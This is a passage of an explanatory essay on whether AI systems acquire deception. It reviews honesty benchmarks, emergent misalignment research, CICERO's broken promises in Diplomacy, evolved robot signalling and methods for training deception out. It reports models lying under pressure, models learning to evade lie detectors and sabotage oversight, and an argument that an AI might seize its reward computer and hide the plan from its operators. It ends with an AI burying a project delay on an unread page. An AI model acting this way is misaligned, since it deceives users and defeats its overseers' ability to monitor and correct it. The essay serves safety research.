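No model was plainly honest in more than 46% of cases. After GPT-4o answered, the researchers also told it to drop any role it had been playing and asked whether it had told the truth. Its reply matched the benchmark's classification 84% of the time. These models all date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages are a poor guide to how systems behave in late 2026.

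Some of the lies are closer to obedience than to scheming. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the benchmark's six kinds of prompt, including one that gives the model private facts and encourages it to tell the user a different story, one that gives it a half-written draft containing falsehoods to continue, and one that asks for disinformation. A model that goes along with these has shown that it will lie when someone wants it to, which is a weaker result than lying unasked. Still, unlike the butler, these models were able to lie, since a few sentences of instruction were enough to make them do it.

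### Do bigger models lie more?

If being able to deceive made a system inclined to deceive, more capable models should lie more. Results from the MASK benchmark appear at first to support this. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

Part of the second figure may come from the scoring. A model can only lie about something it has a consistent belief about, and Ren and colleagues found that larger models have consistent beliefs more often. If a small model has a consistent belief in 50% of the examples and lies in 60% of those, its lie rate is 30%. If a large model has one in 90% of the examples and lies in 50% of those, its lie rate is 45%, even though it lies less often when it has a belief.

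Computing power is also only a proxy for general ability. MASK counts a clumsy lie that would fool nobody the same as a subtle one, so it doesn't measure how well a model deceives. Models of broadly similar strength also got very different results. Grok 2 lied more than twice as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was newer and generally more capable. Ren and colleagues conclude that honesty scores probably depend on design decisions and later training as well as on the abilities a model picks up at the start. Even adding a line that told one small Llama model to be honest raised its honesty score by 12 points without changing its abilities.

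### Measuring a tendency by itself

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues argue that most tests of AI tendencies confuse them with ability or refusal. A model that gets a hard question about risk wrong may be reckless or just bad at arithmetic. So they wrote about 250 multiple-choice questions for each tendency, easy enough that almost any mistake would come from a bias. In one example, a model biased toward red chooses between a red pot holding $100 and a blue pot holding $101. Even a slight bias is enough to make it choose the wrong pot. If the blue pot holds $200, it takes a much stronger bias, so the pattern of mistakes shows how strong the bias is.

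The study tested four tendencies: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, introversion, and "ultracrepidarianism", or giving opinions on things one doesn't know about. Each of twelve models was run with no special instructions and then with seven prompts that pushed it by degrees from one extreme to the other. In most cases the measured tendency followed the prompt closely, with correlations of 0.9 or more. The prompts moved a model's tendencies across the scale without changing its abilities.

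The models also differed in how risk-seeking they were by default. Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 on a scale where −3 is extreme risk-seeking, while Nvidia's Nemotron was almost neutral.

The researchers then tested whether tendencies help predict which questions a model will get right. They used 360 questions, half of which the accompanying text didn't answer, so that a model too inclined to answer would get those wrong. With neutral prompts, a predictor given only the abilities each question demanded scored about 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding the four tendencies raised this to 0.69. On six ordinary benchmarks, the gain was about 0.02 for benchmarks the predictor hadn't seen before and close to zero for those it had. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect tendencies to matter more in long tasks and social settings. This seems likely, since a model can do little on a multiple-choice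 exam except answer correctly or incorrectly.

None of the four tendencies is deception, so nobody can yet use the method to place a model on a scale from honest to deceptive. Burnell and colleagues, who left propensities out of their AGI framework, cite this work as a starting point. A scale for deception would be harder to build than one for red and blue, because even when a question about deceiving someone is easy, the model can infer which answer the tester would like.

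### When lying pays

Many AI safety researchers would say that the human evidence is irrelevant, because people are restrained by conscience and concern for their reputations. They would argue that an AI pursuing a goal will use any ability that helps, and that the ability to deceive sometimes will. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) accordingly puts deception first in its chapter on "dangerous capabilities", and argues that the progress that makes AI systems more useful also creates new kinds of risk.

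A small calculation shows how ability could turn into conduct. Suppose an agent selling used cars gets 2 points for an honest answer about the gearbox and 10 for a lie that works, and loses 10 if the buyer finds out. If p is its chance of getting away with the lie, lying pays when

10p − 10(1 − p) > 2,

which means when p is above 0.6. An agent that gets away with half its lies will tell the truth. If it becomes a better liar and p rises to 0.7, it will start to lie, although its goal is exactly what it was before. Its earlier honesty was only a lack of skill.

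The result changes if the agent also minds lying for its own sake. Let c be how many points the lie itself costs it:

10p − 10(1 − p) − c > 2.

With c at 4, lying scores higher than honesty only when p is above 0.8. Once c reaches 8, lying never scores higher, because even a lie that is certain to work earns no more points than the honest answer. So greater skill leads to more lies only if the agent doesn't care enough about honesty. But a large enough reward can outweigh a fixed penalty. If the sale were worth 1,000 points instead of 10, a c of 8 would hardly matter. No reward would make the butler lie, at least in answer to the constable's question.

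This is close to the standard economic model of crime, in which people misreport whenever the rewards outweigh the risks. Gerlach and colleagues note that only a fraction of people behave this way. Abeler and colleagues' finding about stakes is also hard to reconcile with a small, fixed aversion to lying, since multiplying the reward by 500 should have outweighed it. But people do lie when a house or a career is at stake, and laboratory rewards are presumably still small by comparison.

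Ren and colleagues looked into whether AI systems resemble the car seller with c at zero or the one with c at 8. They asked models to choose between outcomes such as returning a lost wallet and falsifying a financial report, then calculated how much more each model valued the honest outcomes. Models that valued honesty more lied less on MASK, with a correlation of about −0.5 in one version of the analysis. Ren and colleagues take this as support for the idea that models lie when lying serves what they value. It is also evidence against step 4 as it stands, because lying varied with how much the models valued honesty, not with how well they could lie.

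The best human evidence for the opposing view is Ding and colleagues' experiment, in which honest three-year-olds began to lie once they had learned about false beliefs. They seem to have wanted the candy all along but not known how to get it by deception. The car seller behaves the same way when p rises. But adults, who have known how to lie for decades, turn down most of the money they could gain by lying in the dice games, so something other than inability must stop them. We don't know whether an AI would have the same restraint.

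### Telling the two views apart

Both views predict that some capable systems will lie, so finding one that does would not show which view is right. Their predictions differ on what happens when the reward for lying or the risk of being caught changes. Researchers could test this by adapting the dice game. They would give a model private information, reward it for some reports over others, and vary both the size of the reward and the chance that anyone checks. If models are honest only out of caution, lies should become common as checks become rare, and the models that deceive best should respond most. If a model is honest in the way the accountant with the unchecked tax return is, its reports should stay accurate even when it has every reason to think nobody will look.

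Another experiment would change only a model's ability to deceive. Developers could train one of two identical copies of a model to bluff at poker, then have both answer customers' questions about refunds. If the poker-trained copy misled more customers, that would be direct evidence that gaining the ability to deceive makes a model more inclined to do so. If it didn't, step 4 would look weaker. In either experiment, a model might behave well only because it detected the test, and testers would mistake that for honesty.

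Measuring the ability to deceive is a separate problem, because a system that refuses to lie scores zero, just like one that can't. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues encountered a milder form of this problem. Llama 3.2 remained reluctant to answer beyond its knowledge even when prompts urged it to, and they couldn't tell whether it was resisting the instruction or wasn't capable enough to follow it. A system might also deliberately lie badly, which would mislead the tester about its ability.

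Testers can learn more by removing the system's reason to refuse. They might ask it to bluff in a game where all the players expect bluffing, or retrain a copy until it is willing to lie and see how well it does. If an hour of retraining produces fluent, consistent lies, the system almost certainly had the ability already, but if it takes months, the retraining itself may have taught the system to deceive.

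## Do AI systems get deception from people or from pursuing goals?

AI systems can get deception from people or from pursuing goals. Simulated robots with no human behaviour to copy have evolved signals that drew their rivals away from food, so a system doesn't have to learn deception from people. The source is harder to identify in language models because they learn to write from human text, which contains plenty of lies, and developers then train them to earn high scores. A chatbot's lie could come from the text, the scoring or both.

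Where deception comes from affects what developers could do about it. If it comes mainly from imitating people, they might get an honest system by choosing different training text or a different character for the system to play. If pursuing a goal is enough to produce it, a system trained without any human writing could still deceive people.

### Learning from liars

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of mostly human text. Some of the speakers in that text lie. A murderer in a novel says he was at home all evening, and a seller says her wrecked car has never been in a crash. To predict such sentences well, a model has to learn when people lie and what they say when they do.

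Roughly, the model's prediction is an average over the kinds of speaker it could be dealing with:

P(w | c) = Σ P(s | c) × P(w | s, c)

Here c is the text so far, w is what comes next, and the sum runs over every kind of speaker s. Suppose an advert for a crashed car has a 20% chance of coming from a swindler, and that swindlers deny the crash 90% of the time while honest sellers never do. The model should then continue with a denial 18% of the time (0.2 × 0.9), without needing a goal that the denial would serve. Similarly, as Park and colleagues recount, language models repeat the common misconception that cracking your knuckles can give you arthritis, because people write it.

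In later training, developers show the model how a helpful assistant would reply and reward it for replying that way, until it continues nearly every conversation as that assistant. An unusual prompt can still make it reply as one of the other characters.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that a model trained to imitate people picks up human deceit along with human language. People sometimes deceive others to achieve their goals, so the model may do the same. Even if the prompt doesn't mention a goal, the model may infer what a certain type of person would want and write what that person would say to get it. Bengio and colleagues add that people often hide controversial opinions just to avoid disapproval. A model may respond similarly when developers penalise it for objectionable answers.

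This explains how a model could learn to lie, but it doesn't mean the model will lie often. Most adults in the surveys described earlier said they had told no lies that day. A model that accurately imitated ordinary people would be honest most of the time, unless something made it imitate people who lie often.

### Bad advice and a worse character

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on only 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as telling users to electrocute themselves. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

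The averaging formula suggests how it could happen. Suppose a model gives 99% of the weight to a careful assistant and 1% to a villain. The careful assistant gives harmful medical advice once in a thousand answers, and the villain gives it half the time. After one harmful answer, the villain's share rises to

(0.01 × 0.5) ÷ (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 83%.

Training on harmful answers therefore makes a model more likely to act like the villain, who also lies about money and politics. This is a simplified picture of what happens inside a model, and it leaves out another character who would fit the same examples, an honest doctor who doesn't know much medicine. A model that adopted her character would be wrong more often but wouldn't lie. We need experiments to find out which character a model adopts.

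Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned, compared with under 0.5% after training on good advice. But these figures cover harmful answers in general, and a harmful answer, such as a recommendation to rob a bank, need not deceive anyone.

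In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured deception itself. One of their tests counts an answer as deceptive if the model's written reasoning agrees with what it believes but its final answer contradicts it. A small Llama model from Meta did this in 27% of cases before any fine-tuning, 22% after training on good medical advice and 34% after training on badly wrong medical advice. Training on severely insecure code left the rate at 27%, so the effect depends on the data. Mixing just 1% of bad medical answers into ordinary training examples lowered a Qwen model's honesty score by a quarter, but lowered the Llama model's by only 8%.

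*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, covering eight models and thirteen sets of training data. It reports how much a behaviour worsened as a share of the most it could have worsened. If a model deceived in 60% of cases before fine-tuning and 80% afterwards, the shift would be 0.5, because the rate rose by 20 percentage points out of a possible 40. In seven of the models, the average shift in deception was between 0.33 and 0.64. The eighth, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed (0.005), perhaps because its design is unusual and the fine-tuning method reached less of it. Copies of the models trained on the same questions with good answers showed almost no shift.

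The models already gave deceptive answers in 46% to 70% of the tests before any of this fine-tuning. The test prompts invite deception, so these rates don't reflect everyday use. Still, the narrow training made an existing behaviour more common, and most of the deception must come from something earlier.

### Do the villains come from human stories?

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for an internal representation of a bad character in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features, each of which tends to respond to one sort of text. One feature became more active in all the misaligned models they examined. In ordinary text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. When the researchers strengthened this feature in the original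 GPT-4o, the model gave malicious answers in the style of a comic villain. When they weakened it in the misaligned models, the answers became less malicious.

This suggests that the bad advice only brought out a character that was already in the model. Two later studies support this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted the relevant structure from a model before it was misaligned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

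Vetter and colleagues looked for the source of the character. They took features that caused misalignment and searched a million web pages for the text that activated them most. They found fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and a lot of sarcasm. They then trained models on these pages, reformatted as questions and answers. This was apparently not enough to make the models behave like villains. At most 4.6% of the answers were misaligned, and in that case about a third were incoherent. When another model wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same pages, misalignment reached 10.4% and most answers stayed coherent. Material inspired by random pages produced 4.0% misalignment in the same model.

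The villainous content made a difference only when it resembled an assistant's replies. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing character to the role of assistant instead of teaching a new one. That would explain why plain stories had so little effect on a finished model, but it doesn't show that stories like these created the character during pretraining. The models' real training data is secret, so the million pages were a stand-in, and a match between a page and a feature is only a correlation.

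Other explanations of emergent misalignment remain possible. Domingues and colleagues list some based on the intent that the examples imply and others based on the mechanics of training. They point out that each explanation relies on different models and data, which makes it hard to test them against each other.

### Learning what pays

Reinforcement learning adjusts a system towards whatever behaviour earns a higher score. If the system happens to mislead someone and its score goes up, training makes that behaviour more likely, whether or not a person ever did the same thing.

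Suppose a model can't solve a customer's problem. Raters give an honest "I don't know" 4 points out of 10. They give a confident wrong answer 9 points if they miss the mistake and 1 point if they notice it. With c as the chance that they notice, the wrong answer earns on average

9(1 − c) + c = 9 − 8c,

which is more than 4 whenever c is below 0.625. The raters may want nothing but the truth, yet unless they catch at least five mistakes in eight, they are training the model to bluff.

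Bengio and colleagues see this as a general danger of training AI to please people. Developers can't score exactly what they want, so they score something close to it, and a more capable system is better at finding the difference. Bengio and colleagues also argue, more speculatively, that an AI that understood its own training might see that it could earn the most reward by seizing the computer that records it. They compare this to a bear cub that learns tricks for fish but, once grown, can take the fish from its trainer. The AI's operators would shut it down if they found out, so it would have a reason to hide the plan until they could no longer do so.

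That argument doesn't rely on human examples, but it assumes that a system trained with rewards will come to pursue the rewards themselves. Another example from Bengio and colleagues shows that this assumption can be wrong. Researchers rewarded a video-game agent for collecting a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. The example of the bluffing model doesn't depend on this assumption, because it requires only a score that misleading answers can raise.

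### Robots that misled their rivals

The clearest evidence that deception can arise without human examples comes from *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007). The researchers put groups of ten simulated robots in an arena with a food source and a poison source. Both glowed red, and the robots could tell them apart only from close up. A robot gained points near the food and lost them near the poison. It could also shine a blue light that the others could see. Thirty "genes", random at first, determined how its sensors controlled its movements and light. The researchers bred each new generation from successful robots, with some mutations, for 500 generations.

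Only eight of the ten robots could feed at once, so a robot that attracted others to the food could be crowded out. In one version of the experiment, the robots in a group were unrelated and the researchers bred from the best individuals. These robots evolved to shine their lights far from the food. In 17 of 20 runs, the others still tended to approach blue light.

The researchers suggest that early robots flashed at random but gathered at the food, so most of the blue light came from there and following it helped robots find food. Once robots followed blue light, a robot could reduce competition by shining its own light away from the food. Groups with working lights ended up with less food than groups whose lights the researchers had disabled.

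*The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009) used a similar arena to study how robots evolve to stop revealing where food is. At first, the robots flashed their lights half the time wherever they were. By the last ten generations, 61.5% never lit up near the food, though 11.2% still did so more than half the time. Concealment never became complete because its advantage shrank as it spread. As the light revealed less about where the food was, other robots paid less attention to it, so lighting up near the food did a robot less harm.

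Going dark is more like keeping a secret than telling a lie, since it doesn't send other robots to the wrong place. The 2007 robots come closer to deception in the functional sense, if following a light counts as believing that it leads to food. But they didn't understand what they were doing. Each robot's controller connected ten inputs directly to three outputs, which leaves no room for a theory of mind, and its genes fixed its behaviour for life. Selection produced the trick that the robots carried out, much as it produced the stick insect's resemblance to a twig.

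Having a goal wasn't enough to make the robots deceive. Floreano and colleagues also ran the experiment with groups of identical robots, with selection of whole groups instead of individuals, and with both. The food and the points were the same, but in all three versions the robots signaled usefully, lighting up near the food to attract the others or near the poison to warn them off. Deception became the usual behavior only where a robot could gain at the expense of unrelated rivals.

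Park and colleagues describe a few other cases in which the AI had little or no human example to copy. Simulated agents learned to play dead during a test designed to eliminate the ones that replicated fastest. Pluribus, the poker program, learned to bluff by playing against copies of itself. AlphaStar, which DeepMind built to play the war game *StarCraft II*, distracted its opponents by sending troops towards places it wasn't going to attack. AlphaStar is a less clear case because its training began with recordings of human games.

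### CICERO

CICERO combines imitation and goal-seeking. Meta built it to play *Diplomacy*, a board game in which seven players make alliances, break them and try to win alone. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Meta's Diplomacy team, 2022) explains that CICERO joins a language model to planning and reinforcement learning. It infers the other players' beliefs and intentions from their messages, then writes messages that serve its own plans.

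Meta wanted CICERO, its AI for playing the game Diplomacy, to be "largely honest and helpful". According to Park and colleagues, the developers trained it on a "truthful" part of their data and taught it to send messages that matched the moves it expected to make. The developers also said that it would "never intentionally backstab" its allies.

Park and colleagues went through the game records and disagreed. In one game, CICERO played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to help England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany they were ready to attack. In another game, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia and explained that it had expected Russia to betray it first. After CICERO broke down for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

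Breaking an agreement isn't a lie if CICERO meant to keep it at the time. The promise to England is much stronger evidence of deception, because CICERO had already planned the attack with Germany. That one promise is enough to refute "never". A handful of examples can't refute "largely honest", which is a claim about how often CICERO lied. *Human level full press diplomacy some bare facts*, a forum post written when Meta announced the system, reports that CICERO was apparently more honest than most human players.

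*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) calls deception and betrayal necessary for mastering *Diplomacy*. But if CICERO lied less than the human experts it beat, people may lie more than winning requires.

It is hard to say where CICERO's lies came from. The lie about having a girlfriend looks like imitation, since CICERO didn't need it to win and a human player who had disappeared for ten minutes might well give that excuse. The trick on England looks like strategy, since it helped CICERO win. But people play the same trick in *Diplomacy*, and CICERO could have learned it from them, because a filter for truthful messages would probably miss some of their lies. Researchers could learn more by running the language model without its planner. If it still promised to defend countries that it was about to attack, the planner couldn't be the cause.

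### Graders that reward wrong answers

Wang and colleagues tested reinforcement learning on o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They built automatic graders that gave higher scores for inaccurate answers about health, law or car maintenance, or for insecure code. Most of the models learned to score near the maximum. The graders returned only a number, so the models had no wrong answers to copy and must have learned from the rewards to give bad advice.

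The next result looks more like imitation. Many of the models also became misaligned on unrelated questions, which the graders had never scored. In their reasoning, some wrote that they had a "bad boy" persona, whereas the original o3-mini often wrote that it was ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues think the rewards may have drawn on something already present in the model. The effect was stronger in a version without safety training, so the model's starting character seems to matter as well as the score.

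Developers can easily reward wrong answers by accident, though few would do it on purpose. In another of Wang and colleagues' experiments, models that learned to get high scores on programming problems by cheating became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, though not broadly malicious. Users can have a similar effect. Hu and colleagues simulated conversations between a model and its users, then trained the model on the conversations that the users liked. The model became less honest even when only 10% of the users were biased. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) likewise reports that models consistently become less honest when trained on answers that biased users prefer, even without deliberately harmful data.

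These results suggest that imitation and reward can together produce deception. Rewarding one kind of misleading answer may also strengthen a character that misleads people in other ways. A developer who corrected the score would stop rewarding the bad advice, but the character might remain.

### Could anyone separate the two?

The robots and Pluribus show that pursuing a goal can be enough to produce deception, at least where misleading a rival helps achieve the goal. But they deceive only in narrow ways. A robot that evolved to shine a light in the wrong place can't lie about a used car, because it has no language and knows nothing about cars or buyers. To deceive people the way people do, a system needs language and an understanding of what people believe, and so far AI has learned both mainly from human text.

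The ability and the tendency to deceive may have different sources. A model could learn how to lie from novels and court reports, and learn from careless raters that lying earns higher ratings.

Neither removing liars from the training text nor fixing the scoring is therefore certain to work alone. Even without liars in its training text, a system that understood people well could discover that misleading them raised its score. Fixing the scoring might still leave a system that sometimes adopts a character that lies. The robot experiments suggest also changing who gains from deception, because the same scoring produced honest signals when robots shared their genes or succeeded as a group.

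A cleaner test would train four models from scratch, varying both the text and the scoring.

| | Graders who catch every false answer | Graders who miss many false answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary human text** | Lies would point to imitation | Lies could come from either source |
| **Text without deception** | Lies would need another explanation | Lies would point to the scoring |

The bottom right-hand model is the most informative. If it deceived people about as often as the model above it, removing examples of human deception from the training text would do little to prevent deception. If it rarely deceived anyone, those examples would matter a great deal, even for a system trained to maximize a score.

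The experiment would be expensive, and the models in the bottom row would be hard to build. Vetter and colleagues couldn't afford even to add or remove the villainous pages during pretraining. Domingues and colleagues likewise tested models as released, without controlling their earlier training. Researchers would also have to decide what counts as text without deception. Removing every lie would eliminate most detective stories, much history and any account of how to spot a fraud. A model trained on the remaining text might deceive less only because it had a poorer understanding of people.

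## Can deception be trained or designed out while other abilities stay?

Developers can make AI systems lie less often, but no published experiment has removed a capable system's ability to deceive while leaving its other abilities intact. The closest method keeps a model from learning particular facts, but knowing how to mislead people doesn't consist of particular facts. Most other methods change what a system tends to do rather than what it can do, so a system trained this way may be honest in ordinary use and still be able to deceive people if someone retrains it.

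### Keeping knowledge out of the training text

The most successful removal so far was of knowledge useful for biological weapons. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent language models from learning this material in the first place. They wanted anyone to be able to download the models, and users can usually undo safeguards added at the end of training with a few hundred steps of retraining.

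The researchers listed technical terms from about 24,000 documents on risky biology. Their stricter filter removed every training document containing at least two of the terms, about 8% of the total. They then trained models from scratch on the rest. On one version of a test about risky biology, the filtered models did no better than guessing. The models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on the missing subject, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards could. The researchers found no loss in unrelated skills such as common-sense reasoning.

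This changes the models' abilities, though not completely. The filtered models could still answer a question about risky biology if the prompt included a passage with the answer. A second technique, which scrambles a model's processing of dangerous text, made this harder. But an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage got past every defence.

Deception is a poor candidate for the same treatment. A model needs to know a good deal of virology to answer a question about it, but someone can explain in a short prompt that the way to win the two-box game is to point at the empty box. Retraining a model to deceive would also be cheap, because the training could start with existing material such as detective novels. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues think good data might be the main obstacle to restoring the missing biology, since the dataset and test they used reportedly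 cost over $200,000 to make.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. Other researchers had filtered out toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into misbehaving. They suggested that a model has to understand bad behaviour to resist it. Deceiving is an ability rather than a tendency, but like rudeness it takes no specialist knowledge and appears throughout human writing.

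### Stories about well-behaved AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the kind of pretraining experiment that Vetter and colleagues couldn't afford, but they varied text about AI rather than text about villains. They trained four models from scratch, the first on ordinary text. For the second, they removed most discussion of AI, including stories about evil machines like HAL 9000. The other two learned from ordinary text plus millions of synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

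The test had 4,174 questions, each with one good and one bad option. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either give it the values the developers want or secretly give it the AI's own. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option. The first column of figures covers questions that the synthetic documents were based on, and the second covers questions that Tice and colleagues held back.

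| Text about AI | Questions used for the documents | Questions held back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random would score 50%, so the 45% may reflect confusion as much as bad character. The 9% is much harder to explain by confusion. Adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues point out that in many of the good examples an AI considers the bad option and rejects it, whereas the second model had read almost nothing about such choices.

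The effect survived the later training that turns a model into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra stories about bad AIs also behaved better than the ordinary one. Early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to find and correct in later training.

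Adding the good examples modestly lowered the average score across seven tests of general ability, from 49% to 45%, or to 47% when the researchers added them only near the end of training. Some tests showed larger drops, including one of everyday physical reasoning, where the score fell from 66% to 55%. Filtering alone lowered the average by about one percentage point. Some of these differences could be due to chance, because Tice and colleagues couldn't afford to train each model several times.

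These documents change a model's tendency to deceive. They describe tempting opportunities for deception, so they may even teach a model something about how to deceive. The questions cover power-seeking and flattery as well as deception, and picking the better of two written options is much easier than staying honest through a long task. The method also did not protect models from emergent misalignment.

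### Rewarding honesty

Developers can also train a finished model to be honest. In November 2025, Anthropic's researchers compared ways of doing this in five settings where models say things they believe to be false. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a summary of the work, reports that simple methods did best and that training on general examples of honesty raised the models' honesty from 27% to 65%.

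The researchers also asked models separately whether their own statements were lies. Given one lie and one honest statement, a model gave the lie the higher score between 82% and 88% of the time. Models that had learned to lie could therefore usually still tell that they were lying, and honesty training made them act on that knowledge more often. Training could presumably also make models less honest. One of the "honesty" files the researchers released contained only dishonest answers, so training a model on it would probably have made the model lie more. The researchers don't think they used that file in their own experiments.

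In December 2025, OpenAI described another approach, called confessions. After answering, the model writes a second message about whether it followed its instructions and where it cut corners. A grader scores this message only for honesty, and nothing the model admits can lower the score for its answer. In the earlier example, a model that bluffed got 9 points if the raters missed its mistake. With confessions, it could keep those points and earn more by admitting the bluff. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI's model misbehaved without confessing about 4% of the time. Confessions don't prevent the bluff, though, so they are more useful to a developer who reads both messages than to a customer who sees only the answer.

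It is hard to tell whether such training has made a model more honest. Researchers often test their methods on models that they have deliberately trained to lie, but Cooney, Africa and Irving, in *Did you lie?*, found that many of these models don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. A forum post about the study, with the same title, gives the example of a model trained to say that the sky is green. The model may still believe that the sky is blue, may now believe that it's green, or may just produce the sentence as a reflex. It is lying only in the first case. Training it to say "blue" would make it more honest in that case, but would correct a mistake in the second and replace one reflex with another in the third. Cooney and colleagues built 13 new models whose hidden beliefs they could check in the models' written reasoning.

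Developers can also add a lie detector to training. Simple detectors that read a model's internal activity can catch 95% to 99% of deceptive answers, according to *Avoiding AI Deception*, by the research organisation FAR.AI. FAR.AI used a detector to help decide which answers to reward. Some models became honest, and others learned to lie in ways the detector missed. The outcome depended partly on how many lies the detector caught initially. A model that learns to evade the detector is worse than one trained without it, because the detector falsely reassures its developers.

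### Adjusting the model from inside

A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, and researchers can change those numbers while the model is running. To find the ones that matter for honesty, they record the model's internal activity h while it answers honestly and while it lies, and subtract one average from the other:

v = average(h when honest) − average(h when lying).

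They then add some multiple of v to the activity as the model writes:

h′ = h + αv.

A positive α should make the model more honest, and a negative α should make it lie more. Like the minus sign in the box game, the adjustment changes the model's tendency to lie, and it works only because the model can both tell the truth and lie.

Researchers can also use v to measure dishonesty. Astral Codex Ten's *The Road To Honest AI* describes a model that admits to having received a D− while the measurement briefly indicates dishonesty. The model had given D a probability of 39.8% and C 37.3%, and the researchers thought it had been considering a lie. But it might just have been unsure what to write, since A and B had about 11% each.

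On the MASK benchmark, Ren and colleagues found that adjusting internal representations can make models more honest. But a single direction in those representations probably does not cover every kind of lie. EleutherAI's *Aletheia Retrospective*, about a lie-detection contest, reports that all five of the simple internal detectors it tested gave reversed readings on at least one unfamiliar set of examples, rating lies as more honest than honest statements. A developer who steered a model using a reversed reading would push it towards lying.

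### A predictor with no goals

All these methods start with a system that has learned to act like a person and try to improve its character. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, instead wants to build a system without a character. His design, called Scientist AI, would estimate how likely statements are to be true and would pursue no goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the case for it.

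Two features are meant to keep it honest. The first is that its training data separates "someone claimed X" from "X is true". In the earlier example, 18% of adverts for crashed cars came from swindlers who denied the crash. Suppose that 30% of used cars have crashed, and that every seller of an undamaged car says so. An ordinary language model learns to write "never been in a crash". Scientist AI would treat that sentence as something a seller wrote, and work out the chance that the car has crashed anyway:

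(0.3 × 0.18) ÷ (0.3 × 0.18 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 7%.

It has to understand swindlers to get this answer, but it doesn't have to write like one.

The second feature is that training never rewards the system for the effects of its answers. It rewards the system only for explaining a fixed body of data, so a prediction that happens to make someone buy a car earns no reward for the sale. Developers also must not choose between versions of the system based on how accurate each one's predictions are in use, because a system can make its predictions come true by influencing events.

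Bengio and colleagues call a system honest if its answers depend only on its evidence and starting assumptions and not on the answers' effects. It can still be wrong. They then argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among all possible predictors with about the same error, and C is the factor by which training could increase that share. For illustration, if R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many false answers that all fit together, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards such a pattern.

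The proof depends on those two arguments, and C seems the weaker one. A system that predicts schemers well must contain some part that works out what a schemer would do next, and it is hard to be sure that training could never connect that part to the system's own answers. The proof also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or any agent someone builds on top of the predictor. Bengio and colleagues specify what the step that separates claims from facts must do, but they don't supply a finished program for it.

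Scientist AI would keep most of what deception requires. As in the box game, a programmer could use its predictions to deceive by adding a line of code that picks whichever message would mislead. Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, treats this separation of abilities from goals as central. According to its list of research, it follows the principle that understanding of any depth "can be disentangled from preference over how the world unfolds".

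LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the paper, says that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This conclusion rests on mathematics, and the experiments that would test its assumptions are still proposals. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. These products will first be used to monitor other AI systems, such as Claude and Gemini, and block actions that seem too likely to cause harm.

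### Innocent steps to a deceptive result

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks training a capable AI not to deceive is likely to fail even if it appears to work. He argued this in *Deep Deceptiveness* in 2023, after talking to researchers at large AI companies who seemed to think such training had a decent chance of working.

To illustrate the argument, suppose an AI manages a building project, and its developers have trained it to drop any thought like "the client mustn't find out". The project is late, and the client will cancel it if she realises. The AI drafts ten versions of the weekly report and predicts that she will be happiest with those that open with the new roof. It sends one of these, which mentions the delay on page nine, a page she doesn't read.

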